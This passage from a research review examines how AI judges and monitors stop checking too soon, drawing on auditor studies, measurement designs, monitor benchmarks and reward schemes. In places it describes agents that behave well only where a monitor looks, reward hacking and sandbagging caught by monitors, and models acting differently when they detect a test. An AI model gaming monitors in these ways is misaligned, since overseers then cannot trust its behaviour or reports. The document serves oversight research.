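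An agent that can predict where a monitor looks could similarly behave well there and badly elsewhere. The experiment involved people who knew about the inspections and cared about the results, so it doesn't show that AI agents do this. But random checks are an easy precaution. They work best if every session could be selected and the agent can't find out which ones the monitor will check.

### Why human auditors check too little

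Formal rules don't ensure that auditors do the checks. Some auditors sign off prematurely, which means they record a step of an audit as complete before carrying out all its required procedures. *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (Raghunathan, 1991) surveyed staff at the eight largest accounting firms of the time and concluded that the practice was "not uncommon" but did not appear to be frequent.

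Other surveys count auditors who signed off prematurely at least once. They don't show what share of checks auditors left undone, because someone who skips one procedure a year counts the same as someone who skips dozens. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) reports that 58% of Raghunathan's respondents had signed off prematurely at some point in their careers. In a 1997 study of 119 senior auditors, 78% admitted doing so at least once in the previous year. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the problem may have been getting worse, but the two studies surveyed different groups and asked about different periods.

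A 1991 survey of 150 junior auditors by McNair, which Arnold and colleagues also report, covered a wider range of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share who admitted it | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Underreporting hours worked | 62.7% | none |
| Accepting a weak explanation from a client | 60.0% | counselling |
| Not pursuing questionable items | 43.3% | counselling |
| Carrying out a superficial review | 35.3% | dismissal |
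| Premature sign-off | 20.7% | dismissal |

Harsher penalties may have deterred auditors or made them less willing to admit what they had done. Accepting a weak explanation was about three times as common as premature sign-off. It is also harder to detect, because the auditor asked a question and can record an answer. An AI judge does something similar if it notices a problem, reads the agent's explanation and checks no further.

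Tight time budgets are a common reason for cutting checks. In a British survey that Arnold and colleagues review, 60.5% of auditors cited budget pressure as a reason for considering irregular methods, while 41.1% cited unimportant work and 30.3% cited boring work. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) found that harmful shortcuts increased sharply as budgets came to seem unattainable. If this also holds for AI judges, a small budget cut may do no harm when the budget is generous but may cause many more skipped checks when it is already tight.

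In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit*, Coram, Ng and Woodliff varied time pressure and the risk of misstatement, and measured how likely auditors were to take two shortcuts: accepting doubtful evidence and checking only part of a selected sample. Under time pressure, auditors were less likely to take one of these shortcuts when the risk was high, as the risk model recommends, but this was not true of the other.

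Auditors may also have learned that investigating a suspicion can hurt their careers. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 89 senior auditors to evaluate a fictional junior called Sam. Sam noticed that a division's revenue had risen by 7% while its workforce and production space had each fallen by about 20%. Investigating this put Sam well over budget. Half the evaluators read that Sam had found a significant misstatement, and the other half that the division had moved some work overseas and the accounts were correct.

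Sam's decision to investigate was equally reasonable in both versions. On a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 meant Sam met expectations, evaluators rated Sam 3.26 on average when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 when Sam found nothing. The original 2016 experiment, with 96 senior auditors, produced almost the same averages, 3.18 and 1.69. Brazel and colleagues also added a note to the budget file explaining why the extra work was necessary, but this made no significant difference. In the original experiment, consulting a superior during the investigation improved the ratings but didn't remove the gap.

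The researchers call the lower rating a penalty, but it was still above "met expectations". The experiments also had no version in which Sam noticed the inconsistency and ignored it, so they can't show whether a fruitless investigation earns a worse rating than no investigation. For example, an auditor who cared only about ratings would always investigate if ignoring the inconsistency earned a 1, but if ignoring it earned a 2, the auditor would investigate only when the chance of finding a misstatement was above about 22%.

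Misstatement rates are usually below 22%. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites a study of 160 samples from 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement, and 90% of the accounts were misstated by no more than 0.5% of their recorded value. Most of an auditor's investigations will therefore find nothing important, even if every one was worth making.

Rewarding auditors for a reasonable but fruitless investigation can backfire. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments by Brazel and two colleagues. In the first, 112 auditors reviewed a scenario that contained a minor, moderate or severe warning sign. Half of them first read that they had received a reward for an earlier fruitless investigation. These auditors were less likely than the others to act on the new warning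 sign. Their answers to a questionnaire suggested that they thought the reward was luck and preferred not to risk another investigation.

In the second experiment, 36 professional auditors reacted in the same way, but 52 graduate students became more likely to investigate after a reward. The researchers concluded that auditors learn this caution at work. In the third, they told half of 71 students that their supervisor consistently supported such investigations, and those students identified and pursued more warning signs than the others. This suggests that consistent rewards work better than occasional ones, but the students may not yet have learned to distrust rewards.

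### Where auditors and AI judges differ

A training reward that deducts for every fruitless check could teach an AI judge to check less, even though the judge has no career to protect and no reason to find a reward surprising. Whether such a reward does harm depends on how it treats missed faults. Auditors who ignore a warning sign may never learn that they missed something, because nobody else examines the account. But developers can train a judge on cases with known faults and penalize it when it ignores a warning sign and misses one.

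Skipped checks are also easier to detect in an AI judge than in a human auditor. An auditor who signs off prematurely leaves a record that the work is complete, and a supervisor may have to repeat the work to find out that it isn't. With an AI judge, a harness can log every file the judge opens and compare the log with what the judge claims to have checked, although the log can't show whether the judge understood the files.

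The sampling formulas transfer more easily than the psychology because they hold for any collection of items, but their assumptions are harder to satisfy with agents. IFAC lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have a reason not to. A monitor should be more cautious about an agent's account of its own work, since the agent that made a fault may also have written the record of it. Auditors sample mainly because examining everything would take too many people too long. An AI judge may be able to check some things completely, such as by searching a diff for deleted assertions, and save sampling for slow checks, such as running an hour-long test suite.

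## How can under-investigation be measured?

To measure under-investigation, researchers have to estimate what a judge would have found if it had kept checking, so they need cases where they already know the correct verdict. They usually create these cases by deliberately placing faults, called seeded faults, in otherwise sound work.

### Why accuracy and call counts are not enough

A judge can often give the correct verdict without looking at any facts. Chen, Chen and colleagues found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) that classifiers that read only the surface form of two competing answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge that flags everything can also get a high overall score. In Mohammadi's customer-support test, 300 of 400 runs contained a seeded fault. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400, including all 100 clean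 runs, and still had an F1 of 0.85.

Wrong verdicts are a poor guide too, since some come from misread evidence or missing tools rather than from stopping too soon.

Call counts don't show whether the effort was useful. In Brown and colleagues' experiment with false notes, the two Claude judges were more likely to give up a correct verdict when they took more turns (correlations of +0.21 and +0.23), while the other two judges were less likely to (−0.12 and −0.27).

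Four measures work better in combination: how often the judge reaches the decisive evidence, whether it can tell apart cases that have the same report but different facts, how its accuracy changes with a larger budget, and what happens when the harness makes it continue after it has stopped. The first three come from published work, although much of that work concerns either other kinds of agents or judges without tools. The fourth, forced continuation, is proposed here along with a calculation of net gain, and no published study appears to have tried either on judges.

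### Did the judge reach the decisive evidence?

The most direct measure is the share of cases in which the judge's tools returned the decisive evidence. Smyth and colleagues measured this for agents that review files, using their advance list of the lines needed to spot each seeded fault. To validate the list, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the fault, that it stopped doing so once they removed the fault, and that every listed file was necessary.

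*Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of agents' memory, applies a stricter rule to an AI judge. The judge receives a list of required reading for each claim, and its answer counts only after the read tool has returned all of that text. The judge can read a long file in parts, but search excerpts and failed reads don't count.

For the test conversion, the list might contain the diff lines that show the deleted assertions. Seeing the names of the changed files would not be enough. A judge could also find the fault by breaking the code on purpose and seeing that the tests still pass, so the list should include every way of finding the fault.

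Under-investigation is harder to measure in good cases, because no single line proves that a conversion has no faults. The measure works best on bad cases, and on good cases where something looks suspicious but a specific file would explain it.

Researchers should take the figure from the tool log rather than from the judge's own account. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed seeded faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The measure does not account for the resources a judge uses, so a judge that opened everything in every case would score 100%.

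### Pairs with the same report but different facts

Researchers can test whether a verdict depends on the facts by giving the judge two versions of a case with identical reports. In one version, the agent converted the tests properly. In the other, it deleted the assertions. The measure is called paired discrimination:

D = share of bad versions flagged − share of good versions flagged

If the judge flags 24 of 40 bad versions and 2 of 40 good ones, D is 60% − 5%, or 55 percentage points. If it flags 24 of each, D is zero, even though it catches just as many bad cases. A judge that reads only the report gets the same input for the good and bad versions, so its D must average zero, and a D reliably above zero has to come from checks.

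The design is Mohammadi's, but the judges in that study had no tools. For the judge that saw only the request and the final reply, D was zero on the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. When this judge was run again with the same input on a newer version of the software that serves the model, its catch rate on those faults fell by up to 54 points, but D was still zero.

D also depends on the judge's instructions. When the judge could see every step, its D on the same four kinds of fault was 0.69 when Mohammadi asked it only about the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step. A low D may therefore reflect what the developer asked for rather than what the model can do.

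Small differences between faults can also change the result. Another kind of fault added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply. The judge that checked each step flagged one of these promises in all 8 runs, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs combined. If the test had used only the first promise, this judge would have looked perfect, so researchers should write several versions of each fault.

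The reverse pair, with the same facts but different reports, is also useful. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must change its verdict when the substance changes and keep it when only the surface changes. To test directly whether a polished report makes a judge with tools check less, researchers could keep the conversion the same, make one report more polished than the other, and compare which files the judge opens.

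### Larger budgets and forced continuation

Researchers can also run the same cases under increasingly high limits on calls, time or money, as AJ-Bench did with turns. If losses are still falling at the limit a developer normally sets, a higher one may be worthwhile. Researchers should also record how often the judge reaches each limit, because raising a limit won't help if the judge stops before reaching it. They also have to decide whether to tell the judge the limit, since many search agents waited for the deadline once they knew it.

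Forced continuation addresses the case where the judge stops well before its limit:

1. The judge works normally until it gives a verdict, and the harness saves the verdict and the tool log.
2. In a copy of the conversation, the harness asks the judge to continue. It accepts a new verdict only after, for example, five more checks that return something the judge hasn't seen.
3. Researchers compare the loss from the two verdicts and subtract the cost of the extra checks.

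This procedure tests whether further investigation improves the verdict, while the Δ contrast used for search agents tests whether an agent's decision to stop depends on the evidence it has found. The judge should not be told in advance that it will have to continue, because it might then investigate less before its first verdict.

The request to continue may suggest to the judge that its first verdict was wrong, and such suggestions can change verdicts. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, even a hedged note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Notes had the most effect in the system prompt or in a final user message, which is where a request to continue would normally appear. However, a note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of the same length, so neutral wording should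 help.

A second copy of the conversation can serve as a control. In it, the judge gets the same request to reconsider but has no tools. If its verdicts improve as much as they do when it continues checking, the new evidence wasn't responsible for the improvement.

Forced continuation tests only the checks that the judge makes next, which may be poor ones. Researchers can therefore give a third copy of the judge the decisive evidence directly. If this corrects the verdict and forced continuation doesn't, the judge is choosing the wrong checks, and letting it run longer may not help much. If the verdict is still wrong, the judge is probably misreading the evidence.

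### The net gain from continuing

The comparison gives a number for each class of cases:

net gain = L(stop) − L(continue) − C

L(stop) is the average loss from the verdicts the judge gave when it stopped, L(continue) is the average loss from its verdicts after further checks, and C is the average cost of those checks. If the net gain is positive, the judge stopped too soon on this class of cases.

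Results from single cases can be misleading. Suppose that passing a bad conversion loses 100 points and further checks lose 3 points per case. If a judge passes a conversion that turns out to be good, checking further would have lost 3 points. If the conversion is bad and the checks reveal it, checking further would have gained 97. Which of these happens is partly luck, and averaging over many similar cases removes most of that luck.

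Take 200 invented conversions, of which 40 are bad:

| | When the judge stops | After further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 40 bad cases | 16 | 6 |
| False alarms among 160 good cases | 8 | 10 |
| Total loss | 1,640 | 650 |
| Loss per case | 8.20 | 3.25 |

The further checks reduce the loss by 4.95 per case and cost 3, so the net gain is 1.95. The judge therefore stopped too soon, even though continuing caused two more false alarms.

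The test set has a base rate of 20%, which may be much higher than in real use. Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public coding sessions in SWE-chat, for example. To estimate the gain at a base rate of 2%, researchers can keep the judge's error rates and change the mix of cases. Continuing lowers the miss rate from 40% to 15% and raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.25%, so the gain before costs is:

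0.02 × 0.25 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.0125 × 5 = 0.44

This is far less than the checks' cost of 3, so at a 2% base rate the judge was right to stop. With these error rates, continuing is worthwhile only when more than about 12% of conversions are bad. The calculation assumes that the judge would have the same error rates in both settings, which may be wrong if it checks less when it expects fewer faults.

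An average can also hide cases that the judge should have treated differently. Suppose 50 of the 200 conversions have unusually large diffs, and these include 30 of the bad ones. Continuing reduces misses from 13 to 4 in this group and from 3 to 2 among the other 150, with one more false alarm in each. The net gain is 14.90 per case for the large diffs and −2.37 for the rest. Continuing only on the large diffs would gain 745 in total, compared with 390 for all 200. The groups must be defined by information available to the judge before it stopped, such as the size of the diff, and not by which conversions turned out to be bad.

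A test of this size is also rather imprecise. With only 40 bad cases, the number of corrected misses could easily have been 5 or 15 instead of 10. The 95% range for the net gain runs from about −0.7 to 4.6, so stopping may still have been right. Excluding a net gain of zero would take about 380 cases if the rates stayed the same. Most of the uncertainty comes from the bad cases, so adding more of them and reweighting afterwards is more efficient than testing at the real base rate.

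### What existing tests of judges measure

Several larger studies have tested AI judges on known faults, but they gave the judges the material to assess. The results therefore measure how well judges read and score evidence rather than how much they look for. They are still relevant here because more checking doesn't remove errors in reading and scoring.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Their benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 pairs, each consisting of a real research run or report and a copy in which a language model has added one fault in one place, such as an unsupported claim or a misread search result. Two annotators confirmed that only the copy had the fault and that the edit had introduced no other major problem.

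A judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning faults, 54.5% of tool-use faults and 47.5% of faults in final reports. These rates aren't necessarily worse than guessing, because a tie counted as a failure. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning faults, presumably because it nearly always gave both versions the same score.

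Judges did much better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in noticing the fault within a long text. But both models failed on more than 40% of the pairs even when they scored the faulty step by itself. Scoring whole runs worked better for some other faults, such as a report that drifts from the question.

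Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested how severely judges rate misconduct. Apollo, which develops monitors for AI agents, used a language model to insert faults into real coding sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. This produced 2,904 transcripts covering five kinds of fault: exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unauthorised deletions and other security problems. Sixteen models read each transcript and rated it from 1 to 10. The models were told which kind of fault to look for, but not where it was or how serious it was meant to be.

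"Calibration" here means how closely each rating matched a reference rating, not a judge's stated confidence. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, but judges could disagree widely on individual cases. In one case, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline, which changed real data. The reference rating was 8, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Opus 4.8 gave 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2. Sonnet had identified the violation but judged it trivial.

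If a developer flags everything rated 7 or higher, GPT-5.5 catches this case and the two Claude models miss it. All three had recognised a violation, so the misses don't show that the Claude models needed another check. Recording a severity rating as well as the verdict would help in a forced-continuation test, because further checks might raise a rating from 2 to 6 without changing the decision.

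Other language models, which were told what the fault was, produced the reference ratings and reviewed each one in several stages. Apollo Research refined this process until the ratings matched the researchers' view in 99 of 100 cases they examined. The test is still somewhat circular, since judges score well by agreeing with other models. Errors were strongly correlated within the Claude and GPT families, and Sonnet 5 agreed with Opus 4.8 more closely than any judge agreed with the reference. If the reference models make the same errors as the judges, the test can't detect them.

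Human labels avoid this circularity. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested judges on transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. They set each judge's threshold so that it flagged 5% of good transcripts. At that threshold, the strongest judges caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a high score, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. METR had produced most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing that instruction from the record, so real cases could be harder to detect.

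The main problem was false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, and the ratio gets worse as misconduct becomes rarer. If 2% of 100,000 transcripts contain misconduct, a judge that catches 98% of the bad transcripts and flags 5% of the good ones makes 1,960 catches and raises 4,900 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but that the models they tested don't seem practical where it is important to catch nearly every case.

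These false alarms could also mean that the monitor stopped too soon, if one more check would have cleared the transcript. At the error costs in the conversion example, the 4,900 false alarms cost 24,500 and the 40 misses cost 4,000. If one further check costs 3 per transcript, checking the 6,860 flagged transcripts would cost 20,580 and could save up to 24,500, while checking the 93,140 passed transcripts would cost 279,420 and save at most 4,000. A monitor may therefore gain more from checking further before it flags a transcript than before it passes one.

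### Reading from a model's internals whether it needs a tool

Forced continuation is too slow and expensive to use on every live case. A possible alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, to predict just before an agent acts whether its next step requires a tool.

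The method first converts the model's activity over the last 32 tokens into a large set of features, most of them inactive at any moment. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, does this conversion, which makes it easier for people to interpret what each feature responds to. The probe then calculates:

P(tool needed) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of feature values, w contains the weight the probe learned for each feature, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

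The probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half of the steps tested required a tool. The probe flagged about 75% of the cases in which GPT-OSS failed to call a tool it needed, but it also flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool. A similar probe that read the raw activity directly was more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the one whose features people can inspect.

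These probes may partly detect the kinds of topic that usually call for a tool, because features for numbers and formal language were among the most influential. On a second benchmark, the GPT-OSS probe matched the correct answer on 87.7% of steps and the Gemma probe on 77.7%, but Tatsat and Shater concluded that the alert thresholds would need resetting for a new set of tools.

The experiment concerned agents, and a step counted as needing a tool if the reference solution called one there. A judge has the harder task of deciding whether another check is worth the effort. Researchers could train a probe to recognise when continuing is worthwhile, using the results of forced continuation on many cases as labels. The probe would work only on models whose internals the developer can read, and nobody knows yet whether a judge's internal activity contains this information.

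### Are seeded faults realistic?

A judge may find seeded faults much easier or harder to catch than real ones. Mohammadi tested this by letting a model handle 60 customer-support cases with no seeded faults. A rule-based checker found that the model had stopped too early in 13 of them. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 seeded early stops, which is a large difference, though 13 cases is a small sample. The 7 runs it passed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which the seeded versions never did.

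Seeding can also leave clues. In some of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount, but its reply still gave the correct amount because the reply came from the original run. The real agent always stated the amount it had refunded, so its own runs would not have contained this contradiction.

How researchers create the faults can strongly affect the result. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a single monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them. AISI says that showing synthetic attacks resemble real ones is an unsolved problem.

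Forced continuation uses the same cases before and after the extra checks, so some of this bias may cancel out. But if the extra checks reveal seeded faults more easily than real ones, the test will overstate the gain. If they correct only 5 of the 16 misses in the conversion example instead of 10, the net gain falls from 1.95 to −0.55 and the conclusion reverses. If seeded faults are so obvious that the judge catches them before it stops, the test will understate the gain.

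Researchers can reduce the problem by inserting faults into real work, generating the faults by several methods and reporting the results for each method. They should also include some natural faults, found by examining a random sample of real cases much more thoroughly than the judge does. If the net gain is positive for every kind of fault, its exact size matters less.

### Do judges behave differently when tested?

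A judge that recognises a test might check more carefully than it does in normal use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily a model can recognise simulated work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated coding test and one from real use, and asked which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated one 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulation used real system prompts, tools and code, the rate rose to 32.8%.

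These results probably overstate how often a judge would notice a test, because a judge usually has no real transcript to compare against and hasn't been asked to look for differences. Noticing a test also doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks when the simulation was more realistic, although they didn't test how much it checked as a judge.

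There is some evidence that the apparent stakes affect verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports that three open models became more lenient when told that their verdicts would have consequences, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average and 9.8 at most. In 4,560 verdicts with written reasoning, the judge never mentioned this influence. The effect is small, and the experiment measured the verdicts, not how much the models checked before giving them.

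Developers can rerun real cases that a judge has already handled to see whether it checks more in the test setup than in normal use. If the judge opens more files the second time, the test is changing its behaviour. They can also add a few unmarked seeded cases to the judge's normal work. If a judge checks more during tests, a positive net gain is still good evidence of under-investigation, since the judge probably stops even earlier in normal use. A net gain near zero would be less reassuring.

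## Can training or fixed rules make a judge check enough?

A developer whose judge stops checking too soon can retrain it or impose rules through the harness. This section covers training first because training may have caused the problem.

### How a reward can teach a judge to skip checks

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a judge on test conversions, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. As in the earlier example, one check gives a positive result for 90% of bad conversions and 5% of good ones. The table compares a judge that passes every conversion unread with a judge that runs the check and flags every conversion with a positive result.

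| Share of training cases that are bad | Average reward, passing everything | Average reward, checking first | Largest charge per check that leaves checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.960 | 0.948 | none |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.140 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

When 4% of cases are bad, skipping the check is the better policy even if there is no penalty for checking. The check's false alarms outnumber the bad conversions it catches, and this reward weights a false alarm and a missed bad conversion equally. With a penalty of 0.05 per check, skipping is also better when 10% of cases are bad.

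Easy cases have a similar effect. Imagine 1,000 training cases, 900 of which the judge can settle by reading. On the other 100, the judge is right half the time if it only reads and 90% of the time if it checks. Checking every case adds 0.04 to the average reward, so if each check deducts 0.05 from the reward, the judge does better by never checking. Checking only the 100 hard cases would be better still, but the judge would have to recognise them first, and a persuasive false report makes a hard case look easy.

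One remedy is to deduct the real loss from each error, 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, which makes the check well worth running when 4% of conversions are bad. Another is to keep the simple reward and make about 45% of the training cases bad. This gives the judge the same relative incentives, because bad conversions carry a weight of 4 (4% × 100) and good ones 4.8 (96% × 5), and 4 is about 45% of the total. But a judge trained this way might go back to passing everything if it learned that real conversions are seldom bad.

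### When training makes tool use grow or disappear

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, worked out when a reward for correct answers makes a model use its tools more. Their idealised model of training shifts probability towards runs that earn more than the average. Let I be the share of runs that use a tool, C the accuracy of those runs, and D the accuracy of runs without tools. Overall accuracy is A = IC + (1 − I)D, and the share of runs with tools changes at the rate I(C − A). Substituting for A gives:

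dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use therefore grows only if runs with tools succeed more often than runs without them. The proof covers one question at a time, but the averages presumably matter in the same way for a judge that can't yet tell good conversions from bad ones. In the first row of the table, C is 94.8% and D is 96%.

The researchers also experimented with a vision model that could enlarge parts of an image or run code. They fine-tuned three copies on examples containing different numbers of tool calls, then trained all three with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers.

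| Calls per tool-using example | Runs with a tool call, before reinforcement learning | After | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2–3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

The copy trained on examples with the most tool calls almost stopped making calls. The formula predicts this decline in tool use, because access to tools had lowered the copy's accuracy by 20 points before reinforcement learning. Its examples also contained little reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in the one-call set. When Hu, Lee and colleagues kept only the examples with the most reasoning, which made up about a quarter of the text, accuracy improved on all five benchmarks, but tool use did not consistently increase. Training a judge on many examples of long investigations may therefore not be enough to make it investigate.

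Other experiments fit the formula. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), training lowered a vision agent's tool calls from about 0.63 per case to between 0.10 and 0.12. Running code helped with the arithmetic puzzles in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), where calls rose from less than one per attempt to about one and accuracy also rose.

Rewarding tool calls directly is a crude way to make a model check more, because it also encourages calls that don't help. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a bonus that raised tool use to 100% but improved final accuracy only slightly. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool also increased calls on questions the model could already answer, where a call could only do harm. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports many redundant calls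 when the reward covered every call, useful or not.

### What happens when calls cost the model something

The most detailed evidence on penalties comes from question-answering agents. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented an earlier method, OTC-PO, which rewards a correct answer more if it took fewer tool calls. The table shows the method's effect on the smallest of three models, which has 4 billion parameters.

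| Benchmark | Calls per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 8.27 → 4.14 | 27.5% → 28.1% |
| 2Wiki | 3.09 → 1.51 | 66.0% → 52.0% |
| HotpotQA | 2.89 → 0.77 | 45.2% → 30.6% |
| MuSiQue | 6.22 → 1.11 | 21.4% → 15.6% |

GAIA's tasks are long, and the agents had been wasting many calls on them. Ye and colleagues separately analysed 221 GAIA runs from two larger models and classed 68% of the calls as removable. Most questions in the other benchmarks need facts from two sources, so fewer calls can be cut before accuracy falls. With the largest model, the penalty eventually reduced calls to 0.01 per attempt. Ye and colleagues were comparing OTC-PO with their own method, but *AdaTIR* (2026) also reports that OTC-PO lowered accuracy, by 14.2% in one comparison.

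The method that Ye and colleagues propose charges for missing evidence as well as for calls. Before training, another model estimates how many calls each task needs (the budget) and lists the evidence that an answer requires. The cost of a run is then:

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − share of the evidence found)

A correct answer earns 1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u)), where u is a penalty and γ sets how steeply the reward falls as u rises. An agent that makes no calls and finds no evidence has a u of 1, the same as one that uses its whole budget and finds everything, so it gains nothing by skipping the search.

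On GAIA, the largest model's calls fell from 10.66 to 5.20 per question at the low-effort setting, while its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. But on 2Wiki, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the same setting.

For a judge, the required evidence could be the diff. Suppose the budget is two calls, opening the diff takes one, and γ is 1. A correct verdict then scores 1 without the diff and 1.23 with it. At a base rate of 4%, ignoring the method's small partial credit for wrong answers, a judge that passes everything unread averages 0.96. A judge that opens the diff and acts on the results of the earlier example averages 1.17, but one that opens the diff and passes everything anyway averages 1.18. The reward encourages the judge to collect evidence, but to make the judge use it, the developer still has to penalise misses more heavily than false alarms.

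Some methods reduce the penalty for tool calls on hard questions. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), this cut calls by 18% to 25% while scores improved. *AdaTIR* reports 44% fewer calls and higher accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from memory. That rule could mislead a judge. If the judge passes a good conversion without reading it, the verdict is correct, so the case would seem to need no checks, even though the judge could not have known the conversion was good without checking it.

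It seems safer to reward particular steps. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) describes a reward for obtaining the evidence a task needs. An agent trained with this reward was more accurate than the strongest comparable agent across seven visual benchmarks and made fewer calls. *ToolSciVer* (2026) describes training a system to verify scientific claims, with penalties for repeating failed calls and for ending improperly after a tool error. A judge needs the second penalty in particular, because if a tool error stops a test run, the judge still doesn't know whether the tests pass.

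### TIR-Judge

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained an actual judge, TIR-Judge, to run code while comparing answers. It works in a loop:

1. The judge reasons about the request and the candidate answers.
2. It writes a short Python program to test something.
3. The harness runs the program and adds the output to the judge's context.
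4. The judge either repeats these steps or gives its verdict.

In one case, the user wanted a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, and found that the second was not all in capitals, so TIR-Judge correctly chose the first. An untrained model of the same size counted by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second.

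The training reward combines the verdict with how the judge reached it:

R = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

"Correct" is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. "Clean" is 1 only if the output follows the required format and the judge makes at most three calls, none of which produces an error. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge must make no calls.

A judge that gives a correct verdict on a mathematics question without making any calls therefore earns full marks, so the reward encourages checks only where they improve accuracy. The limit of three calls could also teach a judge to stop too soon on longer cases. If finding the deleted assertions takes four calls, a judge that makes all four and gives the correct verdict earns 0.1, while one that guesses and is right half the time averages 0.5.

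Xu and colleagues used about 26,000 sets of answers, some of which were easier to judge with code than others. One version of the judge first imitated a stronger model, while another, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned from its own successful attempts. After a round of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled four attempts per problem and kept a correct one with no errors, preferring attempts that were short or made few tool calls. They then fine-tuned the judge on these attempts before the next round.

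The table gives accuracy on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, using versions of an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Judge | Comparing two answers | Scoring one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 65.5% | 61.1% |
| Code execution, no extra training | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 75.7% | 70.3% |

Being able to run code helped the judge only after it had learned to do so. Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution turned off, to separate the effect of tools from that of training. The judge with tools did better on reasoning and on following precise instructions, and slightly worse on chat and safety. This is good evidence that training can improve a judge's checks, but the judges assessed short answers rather than agents' transcripts, and the study did not test whether the judge stopped checking at the right time.

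*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to look up evidence about long answers. In training, the judge earned credit for choosing a suitable tool only if its verdict was also correct. It reached 91.3% accuracy on the researchers' own test sets, while larger models with tools but without this training scored between 53% and 63%. Training on the same data also raised the accuracy of a judge without tools from 54% to 68%, so the data alone explains part of the advantage. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, barely above the 78.1% of a judge that reasons without tools.

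### Paired examples of when to stop

A judge that learns from successful investigations may pick up the wrong cue for stopping, such as the length of the conversation. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with pairs of examples that differ in one piece of evidence. Their main experiment used simulated conversations in which a doctor questions a patient.

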